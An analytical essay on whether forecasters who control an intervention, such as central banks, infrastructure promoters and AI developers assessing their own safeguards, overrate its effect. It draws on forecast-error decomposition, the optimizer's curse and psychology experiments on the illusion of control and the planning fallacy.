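# Do Forecasters Who Control the Intervention Overrate Its Effect?

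## What it means to overrate one's own action, and how to test for it

Many forecasts come from people who are also trying to change the outcome. A central bank forecasts inflation and sets the interest rates meant to hold it down. A railway promoter forecasts the cost of a line and then oversees its construction. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) estimates the danger that remains once its own safeguards are in place. Each forecast depends partly on how well the forecaster expects their own action to work. The question is whether forecasters overrate the effect of their own actions and, if they do, whether having control over those actions is the reason.

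Even if forecasters overrate the effects of interventions they control, control may not be the cause. A transport ministry might overrate a new rail line because its budget depends on the line, or because it chose the proposal with the most favorable forecast out of twenty. It is also possible that everyone overrates new lines, including their opponents.

A central bank can't separate its forecast from its own actions, because future inflation depends on the interest rates it will set. It must therefore assume something about its own conduct before it can forecast. According to Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, the bank can assume that its rate stays constant or use the path that financial markets expect, as the European Central Bank and the Bank of England do. It can also use a path generated by its own model, as the central banks of Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand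 do. The result is a *conditional forecast*, which is a prediction of an outcome given a stated assumption, such as a planned policy or safeguard. The promoter's cost estimate is also conditional, because it assumes a route and an opening date that the promoter has chosen.

AI developers make conditional forecasts about harm. A *mitigation* is an action or safeguard meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after the developer has counted its mitigations. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of the severe risks its models pose, given its safeguards. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets the rules for its reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff experts draft the report, which covers the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and the chief executive and a designated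 officer approve it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For the company's most capable model, that rating relied on filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model.

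A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) opens with the concern that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect the quality of the argument when developers write their own safety cases. The same concern applies to all these examples.

### Three parts of a forecast error

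Let Y be the outcome and B the *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the action. Let a be the size of the action and β its *efficacy*, the change in the outcome that each unit of action brings about. Then

Y = B + βa

The forecaster has only estimates of these quantities, which carry hats, and so predicts Ŷ = B̂ + β̂â. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

Y − Ŷ = (B − B̂) + (β − β̂)a + β̂(a − â)

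The baseline error, B − B̂, covers everything the forecaster got wrong about what would have happened without the action, including shocks that nobody could have foreseen. The *efficacy error*, (β − β̂)a, comes from misjudging how well the action works. The delivery error, β̂(a − â), arises when the forecaster's organisation does more or less than it planned. Only the efficacy error can amount to overrating one's own action. *Optimism* means that forecasts are on average more favourable than outcomes, whatever the cause, so an optimistic agency may still have its own efficacy exactly right.

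The railway is the simplest case. Without the line there is nothing to pay for, so B is zero, β is the cost per kilometre and a is the length. An overrun means dearer kilometres or more of them. (A jump in the price of steel lands in β too, so even here the term captures more than the promoter's judgement of the plan.)

Inflation is harder. Suppose a bank expects 6% inflation if it does nothing, and believes that a planned series of rate rises will take off 4 points. It forecasts 2% and gets 4%. Counting the whole plan as one unit of action, at least three stories fit:

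| | Baseline | Effect of the full plan | Share of plan carried out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Baseline was higher | 8 | −4 | 1 | 4 |
| Efficacy was half as large | 6 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bank delivered half the plan | 6 | −4 | ½ | 4 |

The forecast and the outcome alone are not enough to distinguish the last three rows, which call for different remedies. A bank that misread the baseline needs better information about the economy. A bank that overrated the effect of its rate rises needs larger rises, and a bank that stopped halfway needs to find out why.

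Real misses mix these causes, and there is then more than one valid way to divide the miss between them. If the rate rises are half as effective as the bank believed, and the bank carries out half of them, inflation comes to 5%, 3 points above forecast. The formula above assigns 1 point to efficacy and 2 to delivery. An equally valid formula, (β − β̂)â + β(a − â), calculates the efficacy error at the planned action and the delivery gap at the true efficacy, which assigns 2 points to efficacy and 1 to delivery. Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, derive both versions for growth forecasts, where the action is a cut in a government's deficit. They conclude that an analyst has to measure the action that governments took as well as the one they planned.

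### Small errors in strong safeguards

Overestimating efficacy by four percentage points would hardly matter for most policies, but it matters a great deal for a safeguard that is supposed to be nearly perfect. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a system and every success does the same harm. If the developer expects the safeguards to stop 99% of attempts but they stop only 95%, 50 attempts succeed instead of 10. The developer has overstated efficacy by about 4% and understated the expected harm by a factor of five.

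In general, the actual harm equals the forecast harm multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − ŝ), where s is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop and ŝ is the share the developer believes they stop. The denominator shrinks as ŝ rises, so overestimating the safeguards by a given amount increases the ratio more when ŝ is high. If the developer believed the safeguards stopped half of all attempts, the same four-point mistake would raise the number of successes only from 500 to 540.

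High figures like 99% often come from stacking layers of safeguards. Two filters that each stop 90% of attempts let 1% through if they fail independently. But if the trick that beats one filter often beats the other, so that the second catches only half of what the first misses, 5% gets through. A developer can therefore measure each filter correctly and still overrate the pair. Twenty trial attacks are too few to reliably expose the difference, because a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts will stop all twenty more than a third of the time.

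Incomplete delivery can do the same damage. A filter that stops 99% of attempts where it runs, but runs on only 96% of traffic, stops about 95% overall if attackers spread themselves evenly. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. That delivery error is not evidence about how well the filters work when they are on.

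### The tests, and what each can isolate

Comparing conditional forecasts with outcomes can easily mislead. A bank may forecast 4% inflation on the assumption of unchanged rates, raise rates in response, and get 2%. The forecast could still have been exactly right about what would have happened had rates stayed the same. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, point out that the bank often does not expect to follow the path it assumes, and that most evaluations had ignored this. They estimate how much of each miss comes from the gap between assumed and expected interest rates, then test whether anything the bank knew at the time predicts the rest. This method requires strong assumptions. In the published version, Faust and Wright (2008) warn that poor conditional forecasts may go unnoticed for longer than poor unconditional ones. Clark and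 McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, still found little work on methods for evaluating conditional forecasts.

One way around the problem is to check whether forecast errors grow with the planned action. If forecasters misjudge efficacy by the same amount everywhere, the resulting error should be three times as large for a country that plans three units of the action as for a country that plans one. A baseline error common to both countries shifts their forecast errors equally, so the slope of forecast errors against planned action estimates β − β̂. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, applied this test to International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth forecasts for 26 European economies, made in early 2010 when several governments were announcing large spending cuts and tax rises. The slope was about −1.1,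 meaning that output ended about 1% lower than forecast for every extra 1% of GDP in planned cutbacks. For 1997 to 2008, they found a slope near zero.

Reading that slope as an efficacy error assumes that governments delivered roughly what they planned and that baseline errors do not themselves rise with the plan. Blanchard and Leigh checked the first assumption and found that actual cutbacks rose about one for one with planned ones. It can fail in other years. For 2008 to 2010, Gros and colleagues found almost no relation between planned and actual changes across the euro area. They also describe how the second assumption might fail. When IMF staff expect too much growth, they will tend to expect the deficit to shrink as well, so disappointing growth will accompany large "planned" cutbacks even if the staff have the efficacy right.

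The slope also doesn't isolate the effect of control, because the IMF does not set European budgets. When Blanchard and Leigh repeated the exercise with forecasts from other bodies, including the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private research firm, the slopes ranged from −1.1 to −0.4, with the IMF's the steepest. Forecasters with no role in the cutbacks therefore made the mistake too. They all underestimated how much the cutbacks would harm growth. That error favoured the policy, but it concerned a side effect and does not show that anyone overestimated how much the cutbacks would reduce the deficit.

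Comparing insiders with outsiders is a closer test of whether control matters. An *insider* belongs to, or is paid by, the body responsible for the action, and an *outsider* is neither a member nor paid by it. The comparison would be direct if both gave separate figures for baseline and efficacy, but usually the analyst has only their forecasts of the outcome. The insider may also know more about what the organisation will do. Coroneo cites evidence that the Federal Reserve forecast inflation better than private forecasters because it was more certain of its own intentions. An insider can therefore forecast outcomes better and still overrate the action, since good knowledge of the action, a, can hide a poor estimate of its efficacy, β.

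Comparing promised effects with measured ones avoids having to guess the baseline. In a randomised trial, the untreated group supplies B, and the difference between the groups estimates the effect, provided the treatment was delivered as planned. If the measured effect falls short of the promise, someone overrated the intervention, but the trial doesn't show why. One innocent explanation is the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option chosen for its high estimate tends to disappoint even when every estimate was unbiased. Twenty unbiased estimates will scatter around the truth, and the highest will usually be one that erred upwards.

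An accident inquiry examines a single case in detail, so investigators can establish whether an operator left a relief valve shut or opened one that was too small. This distinguishes a failure of delivery from a failure of efficacy more reliably than a regression can. Investigators can also learn from the operator's documents what its engineers believed before the accident. But inquiries follow failures and rarely examine safety assessments that held up, so accident reports cannot show how often operators overrate their safeguards.

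Outside reviewers examine the grounds for β̂ rather than its accuracy, so they do not need an outcome and can assess forecasts about harms that have never happened. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. This verdict does not establish an efficacy error, because a true conclusion can rest on a bad argument. Reviewers are also limited by their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

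### What would point to control

Insiders differ from outsiders in more than control. They often have money or reputation at stake in the action, and they work for bodies that chose it, presumably because somebody there believed in it. Their published forecasts may also differ from what they believe. Coroneo notes that central banks use forecasts partly to manage market expectations, and Gros and colleagues observe that published forecasts are often subject to political pressure.

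A difference in β̂ between forecasters who differ only in control would be evidence that control itself matters. An experimenter can come close to this comparison by randomly assigning some people to run the action and others only to watch, while giving everyone the same information and the same pay for accuracy. If the people who run the action expect a larger effect, control has raised their estimate. To tell whether they overrated the action, the experimenter has to compare their estimate with the measured effect, because running something can also teach a person how well it works.

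Field evidence will always be rougher. It would support control as the explanation if officials overrated the measures they run but judged similar measures run by others correctly, or if the error grew with their degree of control. It would count against that explanation if outsiders overrated the measures just as much, if insiders were equally hopeful about the baseline, which they cannot influence, or if the error disappeared once their pay no longer depended on the result. Perhaps the best natural test is whether officials lower their estimate of a programme's effect after handing it to a successor, when they have seen no new evidence and keep no stake in it.

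## Why a forecaster in control might overrate its action, and why it might not

An agency can overrate its programme even if nobody in it is biased, because somebody had to choose the programme from a list. It might also overrate the programme because it gains from an optimistic forecast, or because it can learn little from results. There are also good reasons to expect no bias, or a bias towards underrating the programme.

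### Choosing from noisy estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agency that adopts the programme with the highest of several unbiased estimates should expect it to do worse than estimated.

The proof is short. Write V for a programme's estimated effect and μ for its true effect. Call the chosen programme k and the truly best one j. The agency chose k, so V_k is at least as large as V_j. No programme is better than j, so μ_k is at most μ_j. It follows that

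V_k − μ_k ≥ V_j − μ_j

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and j is the same programme whatever their values. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can change the choice.

To see how large the excess can be, take five equally good programmes whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate falls below x (measured from the true value) only if all five do, which has probability Φ(x)⁵, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. The average of the highest estimate is then

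∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

So the agency overestimates the effect by 1.16 standard deviations. The overestimate is 0.56 with two programmes and 1.87 with twenty.

The excess shrinks as the best option's lead over the others grows, but only slowly. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave an expected disappointment of 0.85 for three equal options and 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the unequal options.

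The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average of all the options. If true effects vary across programmes with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance s², the best estimate of that programme's true effect is

m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (V − m)

When the two variances are equal, an estimate of 2 among programmes that average 0 shrinks to 1. When the programmes are all equally good, τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to the mean. The formula needs no extra term for the agency's choice, because the estimates already determine that choice.

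That holds only if m and τ² are right and the agency uses all its data. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a company that tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favourable tests needs a further correction. They also checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Uniform shrinkage pulled the winners down too far, though it still brought the estimates about 12% closer to the repeat results on average. A version that shrinks extreme results less brought them about 21% closer.

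An outsider who tests only the chosen programme, using fresh data, avoids the winner's curse. The luck that made the programme win doesn't affect the new measurement, whose error averages zero. An outsider who only rereads the agency's original figures gets the same overestimate as the agency. Selection can therefore make insiders look overconfident compared with outsiders when the only difference is whose data decided the choice. Insiders can use a version of the fresh-data test called cross-fitting, which chooses with one part of the data and estimates with another. In simulations reported in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart.

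Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that honest errors can produce persistent cost overruns when projects are selected on their estimates. Bent Flyvbjerg, the best-known researcher on cost overruns, had argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, so persistent overruns must have another cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan for 2010 to 2021, treated the listed costs and benefits as the truth, and added unbiased noise. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Noise with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and noise of 50% produced about 30%. The studies of real overruns that they cite report averages between 0% and 50%.

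Selection alone could therefore produce overruns of the observed size. But Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the noise levels, and they had no forecasts and outcomes for real projects that planners rejected. They also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

AI developers also choose among noisy estimates. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for improving the instructions given to an AI system, describes its raw cumulative gain of 29.4% as optimistically biased, because the largest of several noisy gains is likely to have been inflated by chance.

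### Forecasts that serve a purpose

A promoter who needs approval gains from a low cost estimate, whatever the promoter privately believes. The gain is largest when approval is hard to reverse. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it has entered the national plan, even if its cost rises. A project that gets into the plan because of a low estimate will therefore usually stay there when the estimate rises.

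The Swedish costs rose mostly during planning, and by only about 7% on average between final approval and completion. This fits strategic understatement, since there is less reason to understate costs once approval is secure. It fits selection equally well, because planners choose projects using rough early estimates and then improve those estimates. Planners also change the designs, which raises costs even if the original estimate was accurate.

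Incentives push a forecaster's published numbers towards the decision it wants, which can make parts of the forecast more pessimistic. A transport ministry seeking money for a railway benefits from predicting terrible congestion without it, because a worse baseline makes the promised improvement larger. A company seeking permission to release a product benefits from predicting that the product would do little harm even without safeguards, and that its safeguards will work well.

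Central banks have a different motive, because their forecasts can influence the outcome. Suppose inflation would reach 4% if everyone ignored the bank's forecast, and that it ends up halfway between 4% and whatever the bank publishes. A forecast of 4% would then be accurate. If the bank publishes 2% instead, firms and workers moderate their price and wage rises, and inflation comes to 3%, one point above the forecast. To an outside analyst, this looks as though the bank overrated the effect of its rate rises, but it may have judged them correctly and deliberately published a lower forecast than it believed. The tactic becomes less effective if the bank repeats it, because people who notice the misses will pay less attention to its forecasts.

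Rewarding accuracy should weaken these motives, although an adviser whose forecast decides the action may then favour whichever option is easiest to predict.

### When success hides the evidence

Results often don't show how well an action worked, so a forecaster often can't correct an inflated estimate by watching them. According to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), the economist Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat. A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel when the weather turns cold, which keeps the room at a constant temperature. Fuel use and room temperature are therefore uncorrelated, even though the furnace is heating the room.

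A bank that knows the baseline B and the efficacy β, and wants the outcome Y*, chooses the action a = (Y* − B)/β, and the outcome always equals Y*. Suppose the target is 2%, each unit of tightening lowers inflation by one percentage point, and inflation without action would be 3%, 5% and 7% in three successive periods. The bank tightens by 1, 3 and 5 units, and inflation is 2% in every period.

The same record also fits the belief that tightening has a larger effect. If each unit lowered inflation by two percentage points, the baselines must have been 4%, 8% and 12%. Nobody observed the baselines, so the record of actions and outcomes can't show which belief is right. A bank that believes in the two-point effect will credit itself with preventing 12% inflation. A sceptic can see that inflation stayed flat and conclude that tightening does nothing.

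Offsetting only part of each shock can be even more misleading. If the bank tightens by half as much in each period, inflation is 2.5%, 3.5% and 4.5%. Inflation is then higher when policy is tighter, so tightening appears to raise inflation.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its output as long as there is a gap between the actual and desired values of a variable. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with that variable and −0.999 with the outside disturbance. Such a controller needs only a rule that pushes in the right direction, not a correct estimate of its own effect. A central bank that adjusts rates this way could hit its target for years while misjudging how large an effect each rate rise has.

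One solution is to study changes in the instrument that were not responses to the outcome of interest. *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* uses six episodes in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in effect decided to try to cause a recession to bring inflation down. Unemployment then rose by two percentage points on average. This is evidence that the policy affects unemployment, but it does not measure how much inflation fell.

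Forecasters also get poor feedback on whether a safeguard prevents a rare harm. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, ten years without one are about 90% likely even with no safeguard.

Poor feedback preserves a forecaster's initial estimate of the action's effect, whether it was too high or too low. It can therefore explain why overestimates last, but not why forecasters make them.

### Reasons to expect accuracy or underestimation

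Insiders usually know their intervention better than anyone else. They have seen the failed trials. They also know what they plan to do next, which is one reason the Federal Reserve has forecast inflation well. Better knowledge also weakens the optimizer's curse. When the options are equally good, halving the noise in the estimates halves the expected disappointment.

Some insiders have reason to be cautious, since an agency that gets blamed for overruns may prefer to promise little and keep a reserve. Eliasson cites a study of Italian infrastructure in which the contracting authorities tended to overestimate how much money their projects would need, and suggests they may have added overly large contingencies for fear of overruns. That would be a bias against their own projects, although the same study found large overruns during construction.

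Control also lets a forecaster make a forecast come true. The bank in the earlier example expects 6% inflation without action and forecasts 2%. It plans two units of tightening and believes each will lower inflation by two points, but each lowers it by only one. When inflation falls less than expected, the bank keeps tightening until it has used four units and inflation reaches 2%, as forecast. By the formula in the previous section, the efficacy error is 4 points and the delivery error is −4, so the total is zero and an analyst who checks only the forecast will find no error.

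The Federal Reserve's history offers evidence that policymakers can underestimate the effect of their own actions. *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History* (Romer and Romer, 2012) argues that undue pessimism about the power of monetary policy has done more damage there than undue optimism. In 1930, officials at most of the regional reserve banks opposed easier money partly because they thought it would achieve nothing. In 1971, the chairman, Arthur Burns, judged that even much higher unemployment would not do much to reduce wage and cost pressures, and an economist described to the policy committee a floor on inflation of about 4%.

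Romer and Romer rely on what officials said, so part of this pessimism may have been strategic. An agency criticized for high inflation can benefit from saying that others must solve it, and Burns did press for government measures to restrain wages and prices. But the officials did little with the tools they called weak, which suggests that many of them believed what they said. In the mid-1960s, by contrast, policymakers overrated monetary policy. They believed it could deliver lasting low unemployment together with low inflation, and the expansion they pursued helped start the inflation of the 1970s.

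### Acting too little, or going ahead too soon

The consequences of overrating an action depend on what the forecast is for. A body that steers towards a target will act too little if it overrates its action. Suppose it faces a gap of 4 and believes that each unit of action closes 2, so it acts by 2 units. If each unit really closes 1, half the gap remains. In general, the first attempt closes a share β/β̂ of the gap, where β is the true effect of each unit and β̂ is the effect the body believes it has.

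The Federal Reserve episodes seem to contradict this. By the same sum, a body that thinks its tool is weak should use more of it, and the officials of the 1930s and 1970s used less. The sum leaves out the cost of acting. Suppose the body weighs the remaining gap against that cost by choosing a to minimise (4 − β̂a)² + ca². The best choice is

a = 4β̂ / (β̂² + c)

If action has no cost, c is zero and the body acts by 4/β̂, as before, so a body that believes each unit closes only 0.5 would act by 8 units. But if c is 4, the same body acts by only 0.47 units, while one that believes each unit closes 2 acts by 1. When action is costly, it is reasonable to give up on a tool that seems weak. The policymakers Romer and Romer describe thought their tools were costly as well as ineffective, so their passivity fits this version. The under-action result therefore holds only when the cost of action is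 low relative to its effect.

A body that needs permission makes a different mistake. Suppose a company is allowed to release a product once its expected harm falls from 100 to 20 on some scale. The company believes each month of safety work removes 20 points, but it removes only 10. The company therefore releases the product after four months instead of the eight it needed, when expected harm is still 60, three times the limit.

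Both bodies do half of what they needed to do, but the central bank can see that inflation is still too high and raise rates again. The company has already released its product, and if the harm is rare, years may pass before anyone learns that the risk was 60.

Requiring more favorable forecasts before granting permission helps less than the forecasts suggest. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a stricter threshold increases the average amount by which approved projects fall short of their forecasts, because a project then needs more luck in its estimate to pass. The approved projects are still better on average than those a looser threshold would allow, so a regulator could be choosing better projects while its forecasts appear to get worse.

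### How to tell the explanations apart

If selection is responsible, disappointment should grow with the number of rejected alternatives and with the noise in the estimates. It should disappear for programmes that the agency had to run by law or picked by lot. Rejected programmes, if anyone tries them, should do better on average than their estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau also derive a prediction that can be tested with data on completed projects alone. If forecast errors are added to the true payoff, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turned out better.

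If forecasters shade their estimates strategically, their published estimates should differ from their private ones, and internal documents might reveal the difference. The bias should follow the forecaster's interests even when there was only one option and the data were good. It should reverse when the agency gains from seeming weak or from beating a modest promise. Selection among options gives no reason to expect either pattern.

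Because of the thermostat problem, an agency that keeps its outcome steady should hold on to a mistaken estimate of how well its action works, whether too high or too low, until the instrument changes for an unrelated reason. An agency that overrates its action should also overestimate how bad things would have been without it, because it needs a worse baseline to explain the same results.

Psychologists have also proposed that control itself changes what a person believes, which none of the mechanisms above requires. If they are right, people should still overrate an action when someone else assigned it to them, they gain nothing from a favourable forecast, and they can see clearly what happens without it.

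## Laboratory experiments on people who forecast their own actions

The psychologist Ellen Langer made the best-known claim that control itself changes what people believe. She proposed in 1975 that people have an *illusion of control*, meaning that they expect to succeed more often than the true odds warrant. In her lottery experiment, every ticket had the same chance of winning. People who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while people who had received a random ticket wanted $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024).

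### Choosing a lottery ticket

People could ask a higher price for a ticket they had chosen without believing it was more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* that Langer's tickets carried different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have dreaded selling a ticket they had chosen and then seeing it win. According to a blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues tried to reproduce Langer's result in four experiments in 1995 and failed.

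Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on a number from one to six. People bet 21 cents on average whether they chose their number or the computer assigned it. To check that bets responded to real control, the experimenters ran another lottery in which the numbers had known chances of winning that ranged from 10% to 60%. Choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

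Choosers did report better odds in a few of the experiments. With three identical boxes, one of which held a dollar, people gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average if they had picked it and 32.1% if they had not. But such a gap could arise even if choosing changed no one's mind. Suppose that in both groups, one person in five already believes that the middle box has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, while everyone else believes all three are equal. Believers who can choose take the middle box and report 60%, while those given a random box report 33% on average. The average across everyone is then about 39% for choosers and 33% for the rest.

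To separate the two explanations, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the highest chance each person gave to any box. If choosing a box made it seem luckier, that figure should have been higher among choosers, but it was not in any of the four experiments. Monson and colleagues repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal odds was 22.0% after choosing, 22.2% after receiving a random box and 20.7% before either. Their analysis favoured the hypothesis that choice has no effect.

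Officials may likewise seem more hopeful about their own programmes simply because their agency picked the ones it already believed in.

Other parts of Langer's theory have held up better. Langer and Jane Roth found that people who guessed coin tosses correctly early in a fixed sequence rated their ability to predict the tosses more highly. Eben, Chen and colleagues reproduced this online in 2022, with a smaller effect, in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists that success and one mixed result in its entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance*. Early luck may therefore do more than choice to convince people of their skill. But *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* cites evidence that the illusion is not robust when people gamble repeatedly, as a central bank in effect does.

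### Judging how much an action does

Pressing a button that may or may not turn on a light is a closer model of running a policy than choosing a ticket, which doesn't change the odds of winning. The player chooses whether to press, watches the light, and then estimates how much control the button gave. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which Moore and Fresco found that people overestimated their control by about 0.6 standard deviations, and depressed people by almost as much.

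When the outcome is independent of the button, players' goals greatly affect how much control they think they have. People who were trying to obtain the outcome pressed at almost every opportunity and came to believe strongly in their control. People who were trying to find out how much control they had pressed about half the time and judged it accurately. Someone who always presses never sees what happens without a press. An agency that acts at every opportunity has the same problem, but so does an onlooker who sees only its record.

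These experiments mostly tested people who had little or no control. A person whose button never works can't underestimate their control, so any mistake must be an overestimate. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) extended the test to people with a great deal of control and found that they underestimated it. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a version in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and got it right at 100%.

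Gino and colleagues explain both errors by supposing that people estimate their control imperfectly. A simple way to write this is

ĉ = m + k(c − m)

where c is the true share of clicks that work, ĉ the average estimate, m the share a person would guess without evidence, and k a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the quality of the evidence. If m is 50% and k is 0.8, a person with 15% control estimates 22% and a person with 85% control estimates 78%. This is the same pull towards the average that the correction for the optimizer's curse uses, so even a sensible person with noisy evidence would show both errors. (The formula would also predict an underestimate at 100%, but a click that never fails probably leaves little room for doubt.)

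This explanation does not depend on the forecaster being in control, so an onlooker with the same evidence and the same starting guess should make the same mistakes.

The origin of the data behind this finding is also a concern. Researchers have accused Francesca Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. Gino's collaborators record the origin of their data on Many Co-Authors' page *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, where Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for this paper. Moore has since replicated the second of its three studies in a preregistered study and reports that the results largely match the original. This makes the central finding more credible, though the other two studies still rest on the original data.

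If the pattern extends to institutions, those with effective tools should tend to underrate them. The Federal Reserve's pessimism about monetary policy in the 1930s and 1970s would fit. A developer whose filters stop 95% of attacks would tend to estimate a lower figure and so overstate the remaining risk, whereas outside critics worry that developers understate it.

However, legal authority over an instrument is different from influence over the outcome. A finance ministry may set a tax rate freely and still have little effect on growth. The pattern would lead such a ministry to overrate the tax, because its influence on growth is closer to the players' influence with the 15% mouse than with the 85% one. A developer also has less complete evidence than the players, who saw the result of every click, because it may never learn of the attacks that got through. Those missing failures push its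 estimate upwards however strong the filter is.

### Predicting one's own completion time

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. They distinguished the *inside view*, in which a planner adds up the time for each step of the project, from the *outside view*, in which the planner looks at how long similar projects took. Planners who take only the inside view tend to leave out delays they can't yet picture.

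Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students who were finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted before the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than 30% of all the students met their own date. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days, and only about half had finished by then.

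Students also underestimated how long everyday work would take, though their errors were smaller. They expected to finish school tasks in 5.8 days and took 10.7, and expected chores and other personal tasks to take 5.0 days and took 9.2. In a third study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of the thoughts were about plans for finishing, 3% about possible problems and 7% about past experience.

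The next two studies compared people doing a task with observers. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. Buehler and colleagues matched three observers to each of the 41 students who had received no special prompt. Each observer saw the student's deadline and prediction, plus the student's written plans, a summary of how promptly the student usually finished such work, or both. The table also includes two groups of students whom the experimenters prompted to recall their own past.

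| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who recalled them and applied them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers of the unprompted students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

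The observers were too pessimistic, and their average error was larger than that of the students, who were too optimistic. The outside view misled the observers because the students finished this tutorial further ahead of the deadline than they said they usually did. The difference in average error could be due to chance, but the observers were no more accurate than the students.

This comparison shows that the person doing the work predicts an earlier finish than observers do, but it doesn't show that control is the reason. The students also knew their own schedules and probably wanted to finish early, while the observers could question a prediction someone else had made. Even observers who saw the plans but not the past record predicted 8.0 days, and 59% of them mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students. Attention to obstacles could therefore explain much of the gap.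 A page from Colby College describes a 2012 experiment, also by Buehler and others, in which people who pictured themselves from a third-person viewpoint thought of more setbacks, even though the change in viewpoint didn't reduce their control over the task.

The students also probably didn't overrate their own efficacy. A student who expects to do an hour's tutorial on day five and does it on day seven has probably misjudged when they would start, not how fast they work. In the terms used for policy forecasts, that is mostly a delivery error. The thesis is harder to classify, because students could have started later than they expected or written more slowly. *Backward planning* summarises later experiments in which people underestimated completion times for many personal, academic and work tasks, but completion times alone can't show which kind of error caused the underestimates.

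### What reduces the bias

Reminding students of their past had little effect by itself. They reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish this task several days before it. The optimism disappeared only when they also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habit, and describe how that might happen. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have worked because it made students imagine a worse scenario, whether or not the scenario came from their own past.

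The prompt also left the average miss about the same, at 1.9 days with it and 1.8 without it. Overly pessimistic predictions now balanced the overly optimistic ones. A regulator that sets one safety margin for a hundred projects would still benefit from removing the bias, but a manager who needs to know when one project will finish would benefit very little.

People may resist such reminders because they explain their failures away. Students blamed temporary, specific causes, such as a computer breaking down, more for their own late work than for a friend's. A ministry that blames each overrun on unusual weather or a difficult contractor would likewise see little in its record that applied to the next project.

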